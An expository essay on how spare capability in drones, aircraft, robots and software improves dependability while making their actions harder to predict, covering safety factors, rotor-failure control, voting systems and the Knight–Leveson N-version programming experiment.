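# Surplus capability in autonomous machines: how spare capacity adds safety and makes behaviour harder to predict

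## What is surplus capability, and what does it mean to predict a machine that has it?

Surplus capability is whatever a machine can do beyond what its normal task requires. Machines that have it include an aircraft with more engines than it needs for level flight, a robot with a second route planner, and a language model that is used only to sort invoices but could also write software. Engineers usually add such capacity so that a machine survives faults and surprises, but it also lets the machine do more things, including some its designers never considered. Reliability engineering, robotics, computer security and machine learning each study part of the subject, mostly under different names.

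Amazon's MK30 delivery drone, for example, carries a five-pound box and has six motors, redundant flight computers and no parachute. To test the spare motors, an Amazon team uses software to stop a motor, its speed controller or a propeller in mid-flight. The drone must stay in the air, return to the launch site and land on a pad reserved for such cases. In another test, the team disables the primary flight computer, and a backup must take over and fly the drone back. Amazon says of the design that "no single point of failure can cause loss of control". The trade publication DroneXL (2026) responds that this is a claim about motors. Two MK30s hit the same crane in Arizona in October 2025, another clipped a cable in Texas, and another struck an apartment building there. All four drones ended up on the ground, and nobody was seriously hurt.

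The extra rotors also give a drone more ways to produce the same motion. A hovering multirotor has to control four quantities: its total lift and its turning force about each of three axes. *Controllability Analysis for Multirotor Helicopter Rotor Degradation and Failure* (Du, Quan and colleagues, 2014) models a 1.5-kilogram craft with six rotors in a ring, each spinning the opposite way to its neighbours. In a steady hover each rotor provides about 2.5 newtons of lift. If one pair of opposite rotors goes up to 3.5 newtons each and the other four go down to 2.0, the total is still 15 newtons, the turning forces still cancel, and the craft hovers as before. Because six rotors control only four quantities, there is a two-dimensional family of infinitely many such settings, whereas a four-rotor craft has exactly one. Somebody who knows only that the six-rotor craft is hovering therefore cannot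 work out how much lift each rotor is providing.

### Kinds of reserve

*Spare power* is physical surplus, such as extra thrust, braking force, strength or joints. Engineers measure it in two ways, which *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) distinguishes as multiplicative and additive. The multiplicative measure, the *factor of safety*, is the ratio of the load a structure can bear to the load it has to bear, so a bridge with a factor of 2 can take twice the greatest load it will meet in practice. The additive measure, the *safety margin*, is the difference between those loads. The six-rotor craft can lift 36.75 newtons and weighs about 15, which gives a factor of roughly 2.4 and a margin of nearly 22 newtons. Such figures can make a design look safer than it is. If one rotor failed, the other five could still lift twice the craft's weight, but Du and colleagues calculate that the standard layout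 would be uncontrollable.

*Spare decision capacity* is surplus capacity for choosing what to do, such as backup computers, alternative planners, a larger model or more time to reason. Lussier, Chatila and colleagues describe two forms of it in robots in *On Fault Tolerance and Robustness in Autonomous Systems*. In the first, when a plan fails, the robot stops, moves to a safe state if necessary, and builds a new plan from its current situation and remaining goals. In the second, which works at a lower level, when a single task fails, the control software tries alternative tasks and reports that the plan has failed only once they run out.

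*Redundancy* means having more than one way to perform a function. The simplest form is a second copy of the same part. This protects against breakage because hardware components tend to fail independently, but two copies of one program contain the same bug. To protect against design mistakes, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), a standard reference, therefore requires channels that perform the same function through separate designs. A designer can also use different physical methods for the same task. Lussier and colleagues give the example of a robot that detects obstacles with a camera, a laser and a bumper. In everyday English, a redundant part is one that nobody needs, and manufacturers sometimes act on that meaning. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025),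 Amazon's drone was designed to confirm a landing when two of three sensors agreed, but the MK30 redesign dropped the switches that physically registered touchdown. The reporters could not establish why.

All of this depends on the parts failing separately. In a *common-cause failure*, a single cause disables several supposedly separate parts. The cause can be mundane and easy to miss. Amazon's engineers, for example, looked for cases where one power source fed both a component and its backup.

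The purpose of a reserve is *dependability*, which Avižienis and colleagues define as the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted. As a working criterion, they say failures should be no more frequent or severe than is acceptable. Dependability includes, among other properties, reliability, which is continuity of correct service, and safety, which is the absence of catastrophic consequences. These properties can conflict. For example, a drone that lands at the first odd sensor reading may be very safe but unreliable, because it delivers few parcels.

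### What the machine can do and what the task requires

Avižienis and colleagues distinguish a system's function (what people intend it to do), its behaviour (the sequence of states it goes through to do it) and its structure (what makes that behaviour possible). Let *C* be the set of all behaviours that the machine's structure can produce, and *T* the set that its normal task requires. Surplus capability is *C* minus *T*, the behaviours that the machine can produce but its normal task does not require.

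For a delivery drone, *T* consists of taking off, cruising, hovering over a garden, releasing a box and flying home, all on six motors. Flight on five motors is outside *T* but inside *C*, and the drone has a sixth motor so that it can keep flying if one fails. Any route through a window that the motors are strong enough to fly is also outside *T* but inside *C*. Testing mainly covers *T* and the parts of the surplus that someone thought to list, such as flight with a dead motor or a dead computer, so most of the rest goes untried.

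More testing is of limited help because a behaviour is a sequence of actions, and the number of possible sequences grows rapidly with the number of options at each step. A machine with two options at each of ten steps has 1,024 possible sequences. With three options at each step, it has 59,049. Avižienis and colleagues call exhaustive testing generally impractical, and add that checking that a system "cannot do more than what is specified" is especially important for safety and security.

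Some reserves add much more to *C* than others. The delivery company Zipline fits its drones with parachutes, and DroneXL reports that one drone came down under its parachute in a Texas street in July 2026. A parachute adds roughly one behaviour, whereas two extra rotors add a continuous range of motor settings, and a planner that can compose new routes adds all of those routes.

How predictable the machine is depends on how its control software uses the surplus, not just on how large the surplus is. *Reinforcement Learning for Null-Space Exploitation in Pseudo-Inverse Control Allocation* (Demir, Cunis and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated commuter aircraft with fourteen controls (four aerodynamic surfaces and the blade pitch of ten propellers) for only three axes of rotation, which leaves eleven spare dimensions of freedom. If *τ* is the turning effort that the pilot or autopilot requests,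 *u* is the list of fourteen settings, and *B* is the matrix that converts settings into turning effort, then *τ* = *Bu* has infinitely many solutions. The conventional method does not exploit this freedom and uses a fixed formula to pick the solution with the smallest weighted control effort. The same request in the same conditions therefore always gives the same settings, which makes the controls perfectly predictable despite the large surplus.

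Demir and colleagues then train a neural network to use the surplus to reduce drag, learning by trial and error. They add a second term to the formula, *Pv*, in which *v* is any list of settings the network outputs and *P* is a matrix that removes from *v* whatever would alter the turning effort (in symbols, *BP* = 0). The aircraft therefore turns as requested whatever the network outputs, at least while the linear model holds and no control reaches its limit. But to predict how each propeller blade will be set at a given moment, an engineer now has to know what the network will output.

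### Predicting the outcome and predicting the actions

Predictability can mean two things here. *Outcome predictability* is how well one can predict whether the machine will do its task safely, and *action predictability* is how well one can predict which steps it will take. In the aircraft with the neural network, the response to a turn command is as predictable as before, but the individual control movements are harder to predict.

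A machine's result can be predictable even when its actions are not, because many different actions can produce the same result. Franchi (2026), in *Aerial Manipulation*, borrows the geometric term *fiber* for the set of internal states that all produce the same output. For example, a cart with two propellers pushing against each other can produce a net force of 2 newtons from 3 against 1 or from 10 against 8, and you cannot tell which from the net force alone. At the higher setting, a small change in propeller speed changes the force by more, so the cart can respond faster to its next command, but it uses more energy. A gust of wind also moves it differently. Franchi presents these effects as emerging concepts that still need experimental work, but the mechanics of the cart are simple enough to show why actions can matter even when the present output is right, since two machines that look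 identical now may react differently to the next disturbance.

Predictable actions do not guarantee a predictable outcome. A drone that always flies the same programmed route acts predictably, but if a crane went up across that route yesterday, nobody working from last week's map can predict how the flight will end.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) makes the clearest case in AI research for concentrating on outcomes. It gives the example of a self-driving car about to leave for the mountains in rain and fog, free to choose its route and driving style. The passengers want to know whether they will arrive safely, and they do not need a list of every turn and lane change. The paper treats predicting every step as impractical, and sometimes undesirable, since people often want an AI system for outputs they could not have produced themselves.

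A high success rate is also different from predictability. The same paper describes six hypothetical driving systems that all score 62.5 per cent on average over roads of varying bendiness and fog. One does worse as the road gets more winding, so a simple curve predicts quite well where it will fail, and its owner can keep it off those roads. Others fail under scattered conditions that no simple rule describes. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) also distinguishes predictability from reliability, since a system's failures may themselves be predictable.

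A reserve raises outcome predictability mostly by making success nearly certain. If a machine either succeeds, with probability *p*, or fails, the variance of the outcome is *p*(1 − *p*), which falls from 0.09 at *p* = 0.9 to about 0.001 at *p* = 0.999. The effect reverses for a machine that usually fails, since raising its success rate from 10 per cent to 50 per cent raises the variance from 0.09 to 0.25. The same reserve may also give the machine several more ways to reach its goal, which lowers action predictability.

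A fair amount of disagreement about capable machines seems to come from confusing predictions of the outcome with predictions of the machine's movements. One engineer points to the flights that ended well, another to a manoeuvre that nobody expected, and both may be right about the same aircraft. People also need different predictions, since a customer waiting for a parcel cares about the outcome, while the pilot of a nearby helicopter needs to know which way the drone is about to turn.

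### Surplus by design and surplus by accident

*Deliberate surplus* is spare capability that somebody decided to add, such as a backup engine on an aircraft. Somebody wrote down what the engine was for and probably tested it. *Incidental surplus* is capability that a machine has because of how people built it, though nobody wanted it for the present task.

Software easily accumulates surplus capability. NASA's *Dead / Dormant Code and Safety Critical Software* lists functions that nothing uses, configurations that nothing calls any longer, and branches that cannot run under the current settings. Those branches could run if the settings changed, and functions left over from older products have caused accidents. Aviation engineers partly address this problem by deriving tests from the written requirements, running them, and recording which parts of the program they reach. If the tests miss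 a part, either a test is missing or the program contains code that serves no requirement. A report for the US aviation regulator, the FAA, describes this coverage analysis as a way to measure how complete the tests are and to help show that the program contains nothing unintended.

General-purpose AI models are a harder case. A company that buys one to sort invoices also acquires its ability to write code, translate and argue. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* points out that such models have no specification to check them against and no single task to judge them on. The company can describe *T* well enough, but nobody has a list of what is in *C*. Coverage analysis is also of little use, because a neural network's abilities are not contained in separate lines of code that a test either reaches or misses.

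Accidental surplus can also become a planned reserve once a control system relies on it. For example, aircraft designers choose engines for thrust, but Demir and colleagues note that the engines can also turn the aircraft when its normal control surfaces are insufficient or unavailable.

### The case for a reserve and the case against it

The argument for surplus capability is that engineers cannot list everything that will go wrong. Hansson gives the five standard reasons for safety factors: loads higher than foreseen, materials worse than foreseen, an imperfect theory of how the thing fails, unknown failure mechanisms, and human error. The last three are mistakes in the theory or in its use, and a calculation cannot easily correct for the possibility that it is wrong. Hansson holds that a good engineer would fit lifeboats even to a ship that a risk analysis had found practically unsinkable.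 *Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) sorts 24 principles from the safety literature into four groups, one of which is safety reserves. On this view, extra thrust, a second computer and a planner that can find another way home all protect against events nobody wrote a test for. An engineer who removes them to simplify the machine is relying on the list of hazards being complete.

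The argument against surplus is that if designers cannot foresee every failure of the original machine, they cannot foresee every failure of the reserve either, and the reserve usually gets less use and less testing than the parts that work every day. It also needs extra machinery to detect faults and switch between channels. Avižienis and colleagues warn that guarding against harsher assumptions about faults takes more redundancy and more complex mechanisms, which can make the whole system less dependable. Unlike spare strength in a girder, a spare planner issues commands, and may do so in a situation its designers never pictured. On this view, a machine that can do little beyond its task has fewer ways to go wrong, and the people around it know what to expect. It should stop and wait for a person when it meets something outside its abilities.

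## How does spare power make a machine more dependable?

The demand on a machine and its strength both vary. Wind and payload change how much thrust a drone needs, while wear and battery charge change how much it can produce, so a drone that is strong enough on average will sometimes be too weak. Spare power makes this happen less often, and engineers can estimate how much less.

### The chance of a shortfall

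From here on, let *C* be a machine's capacity (no longer its set of possible behaviours) and *D* the demand on it, in the same units. The machine falls short whenever *C* − *D* is negative. If *C* and *D* vary independently and each follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, then so does their difference. Its mean is the difference between the two means. Its variance is the sum of the two variances, because uncertainty about either quantity adds to the uncertainty about the gap. Dividing the mean gap by its standard deviation gives the *reliability index*:

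*β* = (mean of *C* − mean of *D*) / √(variance of *C* + variance of *D*)

The index *β* is the number of standard deviations between the average gap and zero. Duke University's engineering course notes, *Limit State, Reliability Index, and Safety Factors* (2026), give the chance of a shortfall as Φ(−*β*), the share of a bell curve more than *β* standard deviations below its mean.

Suppose demand averages 100 with a standard deviation of 20, and capacity averages 150 with a standard deviation of 15. The average gap is 50 and its standard deviation is √(400 + 225) = 25, so the index is 50/25 = 2 and the chance of a shortfall is about 2.3 per cent, or one occasion in 44. With an average capacity of 200 and the same standard deviations, the index is 4 and the chance is about 0.003 per cent, or one in 32,000.

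Adding reserve capacity has diminishing returns. A machine with an average capacity of 100 would fall short half the time, so the first 50 units of reserve prevent nearly 48 failures in every 100 occasions, and the next 50 prevent only about two more. Reducing uncertainty also makes failure less likely. If better manufacturing and forecasting halved both standard deviations, the machine with a capacity of 150 would reach an index of 4 with no added strength. Its factor of safety would still be 1.5, so that figure alone is not enough to work out how likely a failure is.

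The very small probabilities are the least reliable because they depend most on the assumptions. The Duke notes also include a version for lognormal variables, which cannot fall below zero and have a longer tail of high values. The assumption of independence may also be wrong, because a cold, windy day can increase the thrust a drone needs while weakening its battery. The table shows results for these alternatives with the same means and standard deviations.

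| Assumption | Shortfall at capacity 150 | Shortfall at capacity 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, independent | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| Lognormal, independent | 2.9% | 0.04% |
| Normal, correlation of −0.5 | 5.0% | 0.05% |

The answers differ by a factor of about two for the smaller reserve and up to 16 for the larger one. For the larger reserve, a few months of ordinary operating data would not be enough to tell which answer is right. More capacity helps in every row, but I would not rely much on "one in 32,000" as a forecast.

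### Saturation

A moving machine constantly needs reserve capacity to correct errors before they grow. Its controller compares what the machine is doing with what it should be doing, and sends corrections to the *actuators* (the motors, brakes or control surfaces that move it). When the actuators *saturate*, or reach their limits, the controller cannot correct a further disturbance in that direction, however good its software is. *Control authority* is how strongly a controller is able and permitted to move the machine, and the unused part is its reserve for the next disturbance, such as a gust of wind. A car with spare braking force has a similar reserve, as does a robot arm with an extra joint to use when another reaches its limit.

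Spare actuator capacity matters most in machines that are unstable without control. Stein (2003), in the lecture *Respect the Unstable*, stresses that a controller makes such a machine only locally stable, meaning that it can correct small deviations but not large ones. In a simple model, a deviation *x* grows by itself at a rate *ax*, and the actuators can push it back at a rate of at most *U*. The deviation shrinks only if *U* is greater than *ax*, so the machine can recover only while *x* is below *U*/*a*. Above that limit, full effort only slows the growth. If *a* is 2 per second and *U* is 10 units per second, the limit is 5 units. If countering a steady wind already takes up 6 of the 10, the limit in the wind's direction falls to 2 units.

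A machine can run out of speed as well as force. The Saab Gripen is a fighter with an aerodynamically unstable airframe, and Rundqwist, Stahl-Gunnarsson and Enhagen (1997), in *Rate limiters with phase compensation in JAS 39 Gripen*, give its typical stability margin as 45 degrees of phase. This means corrections can arrive roughly an eighth of a cycle later than designed before an oscillation stops dying away. A control surface that is already moving as fast as it can lags behind its commands, which uses up that margin. The Saab engineers warn that this drastically reduces stability and makes the pilot's own corrections more likely to feed the oscillation. Stein uses the Gripen prototype that crashed on landing in February 1989, leaving the pilot with minor injuries, as an example of how dangerous unstable machines can be.

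A rotor has the most authority, meaning it can raise its thrust fastest, well below full power. Thrust rises with the square of rotor speed, so a slow rotor gains little thrust from a small increase in speed. A rotor near its top speed uses almost all its torque to overcome air drag and can barely accelerate. Silano (2026), in *Readiness Barrier Functions*, multiplies the two effects and finds that authority peaks at 58 per cent of top speed, where drag takes up a third of the torque. Thrust at that speed is also a third of the maximum, so a drone whose full thrust is three times its weight has peak authority when it hovers. By the same formula, each rotor of a hovering drone has 92 per cent of its peak authority if full thrust is twice the weight, 71 per cent if it is 1.5 times, and none if the two are equal.

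Uncertainty about the motors reduces this reserve, as it did in the index. Silano simulated a controller designed to keep authority above a guaranteed floor. When the real motor torque and drag differed from the assumed values by up to 10 per cent, authority fell below the floor on 46 per cent of the simulated craft. With a more cautious version, authority never fell below the guaranteed floor, but that version could guarantee only 81 per cent as much authority in each direction. With errors of up to 30 per cent, it could guarantee about half as much.

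### Losing a rotor

When a multirotor loses a rotor, it tips towards the failed rotor's side. The simplest remedy is to shut down the opposite rotor too, which restores the balance but further reduces the available thrust. A craft that starts with *n* equal rotors and a thrust-to-weight ratio of *k* then has a ratio of *k*(*n* − 2)/*n*.

At a thrust-to-weight ratio of 2, each rotor of an octocopter can lift a quarter of the craft's weight, so if two fail, the remaining six can lift 1.5 times the weight. Each rotor of a quadcopter can lift half the weight, so after the same loss the remaining two can lift only the weight itself. The quadcopter can just hover in still air with both motors at full thrust, and it has no thrust left to stop a descent or resist a gust. Ignoring drag, the greatest sideways acceleration at constant height is *g*√(*r*² − 1), where *r* is the remaining ratio and *g*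 is the acceleration due to gravity. This is 1.1 *g* for the octocopter and zero for the quadcopter.

These figures count thrust alone and ignore heading. Each rotor twists the body in the direction opposite to its spin, so designers usually make neighbouring rotors spin in opposite directions. On an octocopter built this way, rotors opposite each other spin in the same direction, so shutting down an opposite pair leaves four rotors turning one way and two the other. To stop the body from spinning, the four have to run at half thrust, which reduces the total to 1.0 times the weight. A controller that instead keeps the opposite rotor running and rebalances all seven can reach about 1.4. The usable reserve therefore depends on the software as well as the motors.

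Saturation also explains why the standard six-rotor craft is uncontrollable after losing a rotor, as Du and colleagues calculated, even though it has thrust to spare. The turning forces cancel only if the opposite rotor stops completely. A stopped rotor that cannot reverse is at its lower limit. It can add lift on its side but not reduce it, so the craft cannot correct some disturbances.

Rearranging the rotors can solve this without adding power. *A Morphing-Designed Hexarotor Prototype combining Practical Resilience and Efficiency* (Bronz, Hamandi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 750-gram craft with a thrust-to-weight ratio of about 2.5. Its arms can pivot in flight, moving the six rotors between the usual evenly spaced star and a Y in which they overlap in pairs. Earlier work had shown that the Y shape survives the loss of a rotor but flies only 60 per cent as long as the star on the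 same battery, because overlapping propellers disturb each other's air. In theory, any shift from the star towards the Y is enough to keep control after a rotor fails. In flight tests, the arms had to pivot past a certain angle before the craft could hold its position and stay as steady after a failure as before it. At some angles past that point, the craft still used about as little power as in the star shape. Bronz and colleagues do not claim that the same angles would suit other craft.

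### Flying on the rotors that remain

A quadcopter that loses a rotor can also stay in the air by giving up part of its task. In *Stability and control of a quadrocopter* (2014), Mueller and D'Andrea used a controller that stops trying to control the craft's heading. The rotors' twisting forces no longer cancel, so the body spins faster until air drag balances them. The controller tilts the axis of the spin to move sideways and adjusts total thrust to climb or descend. In one test, they disabled a propeller while the craft hovered at two metres. The craft built up its spin for 0.62 seconds before the new controller took over, then held its position, moved a metre sideways on command and landed softly.

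Mueller and D'Andrea's craft weighed half a kilogram and had a thrust-to-weight ratio of about 3.1, and it needed much of that reserve to fly on two opposite propellers. The calculated requirement was 2.45 newtons from each. In flight, the propellers ran at settings that should have produced about 3.0 newtons each, but the craft still hovered some 2.4 metres below its target height. The researchers attributed this to propellers producing less thrust when the whole body is spinning. A similar craft with a ratio of exactly 2 could produce at most 2.45 newtons per propeller, so it would probably have sunk. Flight on one propeller required 5.37 newtons from a propeller that could produce 3.8, so the researchers tested that case only in a simulation with the thrust limit doubled.

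More recent work has tested the method outside the laboratory. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments*, jammed a motor on a hovering quadcopter by hitting its propeller with a wooden stick. The software detected the failure within 27 milliseconds. The craft fell from 1.0 metre to 0.45 metres and then climbed back, spinning nearly twice a second. In another test, a craft with a failed rotor flew autonomously through a forest at 0.8 metres per second, passing through a gap less than a metre wide. Its route planner used a conservative limit, the thrust of only two rotors. Strong wind and the loss of two rotors remain unsolved problems for this system.

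Spare thrust is of little use if a failure is detected too late. In simulation, Zhou and colleagues compared their detector with an earlier one, using the same type of controller for both. When a propeller failed in forward flight, their detector took 0.184 seconds to detect the failure and the craft survived 90 per cent of the time, compared with 0.253 seconds and 60 per cent for the earlier one. When a propeller failed during take-off, the craft crashed with the earlier detector, which took about 0.2 seconds, but took off successfully with the new one, which took 0.02 seconds.

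Al Lawati and Akhtar (2026), in *Quasi-Static Fault-Tolerant Feedback Control of a Quadrotor under Rotor Failure*, prove that, under stated conditions, a quadcopter already following a path stays on it after losing a rotor. But the proof assumes that the failure is detected instantly, and the model allows any positive thrust, so the rotors cannot saturate. They tested the controller only in simulation. The half-metre drop in Zhou and colleagues' experiment suggests that a real machine may leave its path when those assumptions do not hold.

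Researchers disagree about whether a spinning quadcopter is safe. In Robohub's *Quadrocopter failsafe algorithm* (2013), Mueller argues that extra rotors add weight and reduce payload, whereas the new algorithm needs only standard hardware and makes quadcopters suitable for safety-critical work. Even a quadcopter too weak to stay up could use it to steer away from people as it falls. Bronz and colleagues consider the spin itself dangerous because of the energy it carries, and they do not count any quadcopter as resilient. I think both positions are reasonable because they concern different tasks. Spinning is a good way to save the aircraft over an empty field, but it is much less acceptable when the aircraft has to land beside a person.

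### What happens when operators use up the reserve

These calculations all assume that the reserve is still there when something fails. The safety researcher David Woods doubts that it usually will be. In a 2025 interview for Counter-Errorism's *Episode 15*, he describes the "law of stretched systems": when a new capability arrives, leaders usually exploit it rather than keep it as a buffer or use it to lighten the workload. In *Video 7 The Laws of Fluency and Stretched Systems*, he adds that adaptations that keep a system working can make it brittle later if nobody manages them.

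This can completely undo an improvement. Suppose, with the earlier numbers, that engineers raise a machine's capacity from 150 to 200 and its operator responds by raising average demand from 100 to 150. The index returns to 2 and the chance of a shortfall to 2.3 per cent. If the swings in demand grow in proportion, the chance rises to 6.8 per cent, which is worse than before the upgrade. Likewise, suppose an octocopter with a thrust-to-weight ratio of 2 takes on a payload of half its own weight. If it loses a rotor and shuts down the opposite one, it can lift exactly its new total weight, which makes it no better off than the quadcopter.

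Using up some of a reserve can be sensible. The Duke notes add the cost of building a machine to the cost of failure multiplied by its probability, and in their illustration the total is lowest at an index of 2.7, where the chance of failure is about 0.35 per cent. Beyond that point, extra strength costs more than the failures it prevents. But an operator who gains from a heavier payload may not bear the full cost of a crash. Woods's law describes a tendency without giving a rate, so a designer cannot use it to predict how much of a particular margin will survive.

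The usual way to protect a reserve is to set a rule. Airline crews, for example, must plan to land with a final reserve of fuel untouched, and must declare an emergency if they expect to land with less. They may burn that fuel if they have to, but they cannot use it routinely. The rule works because fuel is easy to measure, the limit is clear, and crossing it has immediate consequences. A maximum take-off weight could protect a drone's spare thrust in a similar way.

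The rule answers Woods's point for the quantity it names, but operators can still use up everything above the minimum, and a fixed minimum does not grow when conditions become more variable. Control authority is also harder to protect than fuel, because it changes from second to second and no gauge shows it. Silano's controller is one attempt to write such a rule into software. When a commanded movement would take control authority below the minimum, the controller follows the command less exactly. But if the operator loads the drone until it flies near its maximum thrust, there may be no minimum that any controller can guarantee while still flying the mission.

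## Does spare decision capacity protect a machine in the same way?

A spare rotor helps no matter why the first one stopped, provided the same cause has not stopped both. A spare computer or planner must also get right what the first one got wrong, which an identical copy of a program cannot do. The protection therefore depends on how differently the two fail and on how the machine chooses between them.

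### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

In the early 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine, or a brain, could compute reliably with parts that sometimes give the wrong answer. His solution replaced each wire with a bundle of wires carrying the same message, and each component with a row of components doing the same computation. Further rows of components then restored the signal by increasing the share of wires that carried the majority message.

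Building a reliable machine from unreliable components can take a great many parts. In *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units*, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch considers components that have two inputs and make a mistake once in 200 operations. To make only one mistake in a million, the machine needs 5,000 components in place of each one, followed by two more rows of 5,000 to restore the signal. His colleague Leo Verbeek later achieved the same reliability with ten components per row by connecting every component to every wire in the bundle that carries the signal.

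All ten still do the same job. As such a machine approaches perfect reliability, the useful computation per component falls towards zero. McCulloch compares this approach to repeating a message over a noisy telephone line until it gets through. Engineers knew that a well-chosen code protects a message more efficiently than repetition, and Jack Cowan and Shmuel Winograd extended the use of such codes to computation. In their design, each row decodes what it receives, computes, and encodes the result for the next row. This spreads each function over many components and gives each component a part in several functions.

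The inner workings of the more efficient design are harder to follow. A component may serve one purpose in one computation and another a moment later, so nobody can assign it a fixed function, even when the network is working correctly. McCulloch compares trying to do so to asking what the third letter of English words is for. One can still say what the network as a whole computes and predict its outcome, but not the activity of any one part.

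### Authority that moves to the best-informed module

McCulloch also considered which part of a machine should be in charge. Under *redundancy of potential command*, any of several modules can take command, and the one with the most relevant information at the time does so. McCulloch and the engineer William Kilmer took the idea from the reticular formation, a network in the core of the brainstem which, on their account, commits the whole animal to one mode of behaviour at a time.

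*Development of Visual, Contact … Subsystems* (Sutro, Convers and colleagues, 1967) describes a decision subsystem for a Mars rover that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was studying for NASA. The test version of the rover has four modes: look, move, rest and maintenance. Only one can be active at a time. The rover cannot look while it moves, for example, because nothing steadies its cameras. The decision subsystem picks the mode and settles disagreements between the senses, while people on Earth keep overall command.

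*Control and Command Systems Concepts from Early Work on a Mars Rover* (de Blasio, Moreno-Díaz and Moreno-Díaz), later co-written by a member of the project, describes how the modules would agree. Each module receives only part of the sensor data, with some overlap between modules, and makes its own diagnosis. The modules then exchange diagnoses. Those with the most relevant information "cry louder", in McCulloch's phrase, and influence the others until nearly all of them choose the same mode. They have to agree quickly, or the wheels might follow one mode while the cameras follow another. The design has no central vote counter, because a failure there would disable the whole rover. In a simulation by Kilmer and McCulloch, twelve connected modules behaved as a unit and moved from one stable mode to another as their inputs changed.

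The arrangement copes with damage because any informed module that survives can change the others' decision. Suppose a rover has twelve modules and three of them receive signs of a dangerous slope. If four modules fail at random, the chance of losing all three informed modules is 9 in 495, or 1.8 per cent. If a single fixed module were in charge, the same damage would disable it a third of the time. These figures assume that damage strikes at random. A power fault that cut off all three informed modules together would defeat the scheme.

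Nobody can predict which module will decide, because that depends on what the rover meets. On loose ground it may be a module that receives wheel data, and in front of a boulder one that receives camera images. After damage, it may be a different module again. But an engineer can predict that the rover will end up in one of four modes, which limits how surprising its behaviour can be. The scheme also depends on confident modules usually being right. A module with a faulty sensor could be confident but wrong, and would then override modules that had the right answer.

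### Two votes out of three

Voting does not require the machine to judge which unit is best informed. Three units work out the same answer, and the machine uses whatever answer at least two of them give. Suppose each unit is right with probability *p* and the units fail independently. All three are right with probability *p*³, and exactly two are right with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*). Adding these gives the reliability of the trio:

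*R* = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

If *p* is 0.99, a single unit fails once in 100 occasions and the trio fails about three times in 10,000. Voting helps only when each unit is right more than half the time. With *p* at 0.4, for example, the trio is right only 35 per cent of the time.

The vote is much more likely to fail if some failures have a common cause. Suppose that each unit still fails 1 per cent of the time, but a tenth of those failures come from causes that disable all the units together. Shared causes then make the vote fail with probability 0.001, and separate failures add about 0.00024. The total of about 0.00124 is about four times the figure for independent failures, and about 80 per cent of it comes from shared causes.

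| Units voting | Chance of failure, all causes separate | Chance of failure, a tenth of causes shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.0003 | 0.00124 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.00101 |

When failures share causes, going from three units to five hardly helps, and adding more can never bring the chance of failure below 0.001. Separating the units better is more effective. If only 1% of failures had shared causes, a three-unit system would fail with probability 0.0004.

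Shared causes can be physical. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Shared causes can also be in the software, as when two identical navigation units failed almost simultaneously on the first Ariane 5 rocket.

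### Do separately written programs fail separately?

*N-version programming* is an attempt to give software the independence that hardware parts often have. Several teams write programs from the same specification without consulting one another, and the machine chooses among the results by vote. Liming Chen and Algirdas Avižienis proposed it in 1978. The usual calculation of its benefits assumed that the programs would fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in an experiment published in full in 1986.

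Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program checked simulated radar reflections against 15 mostly geometrical conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson first required each program to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that a shared set would not filter out common mistakes. They then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and recorded a failure whenever any of a program's 241 output values differed from that of a heavily tested reference program.

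Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But failures often coincided, and on some inputs eight programs failed at once. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 127 times. This actually happened 1,255 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*.

Programmers who never meet can still make the same mistakes, because some parts of a problem are harder than others. David Eckhardt and Larry Lee had put this into mathematical form in 1985. Let *θ* be the chance that a newly written program fails on a given input. Two separately written programs both fail on that input with probability *θ*². Averaged over all inputs, this is:

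mean of *θ*² = (mean of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*

The usual calculation includes only the first term. The second is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others. In the experiment, programs failed on average on 7 inputs in 10,000. If all inputs were equally hard, two independently written programs would both fail on about one input in two million. If instead all the failures fell within the hardest 1 per cent of inputs, and each program failed on 7 per cent of those, both would fail on about one input in 20,000, a hundred times as often.

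Avižienis and three former students objected strongly, arguing that the students who wrote the programs had worked casually and tested too little, and that the task was too small to allow much diversity. They also cited a stricter experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in which identical faults were rare. One of them, Mark Joseph, added that voting produces a wrong result only if a majority of programs make similar errors at the same time, whereas the experiment had counted every case in which a majority failed, whether or not the errors were similar.

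Knight and Leveson respond to these points in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their programs failed on an average of 0.07 per cent of inputs, compared with 27 per cent in an earlier UCLA study, although that study may have used deliberately difficult inputs. The stricter experiment had counted identical faults in the code, which is a poor guide to whether programs fail together, because different faults can cause failures on the same input. Knight and Leveson found no evidence that it had tested whether failures were independent. Its 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms, which left programmers less room to differ. A NASA-led study, in which one of the critics took part, did test the assumption of independence, on 20 programs from four universities, and also rejected it.

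The reply is convincing on the main question. Joseph's point about dissimilar errors has more force for machines that can respond safely to a warning, since disagreement between programs at least provides one. A Swedish railway system compares two programs and turns the signals red if their results differ. The Airbus A310 responds to a disagreement by disconnecting its computer control of the wing flaps and slats, and the crew can still land safely. An aircraft that is unstable without continuous control also needs a correct answer. Knight and Leveson observe that if giving no answer counted as success, a program that always aborted would be perfectly reliable.

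The use of students remains a weakness, and the UCLA experiments also used them. Only weak evidence suggests that experience might not help much. One participant with more than ten years of professional programming experience made mistakes that coincided with those of a student who had none.

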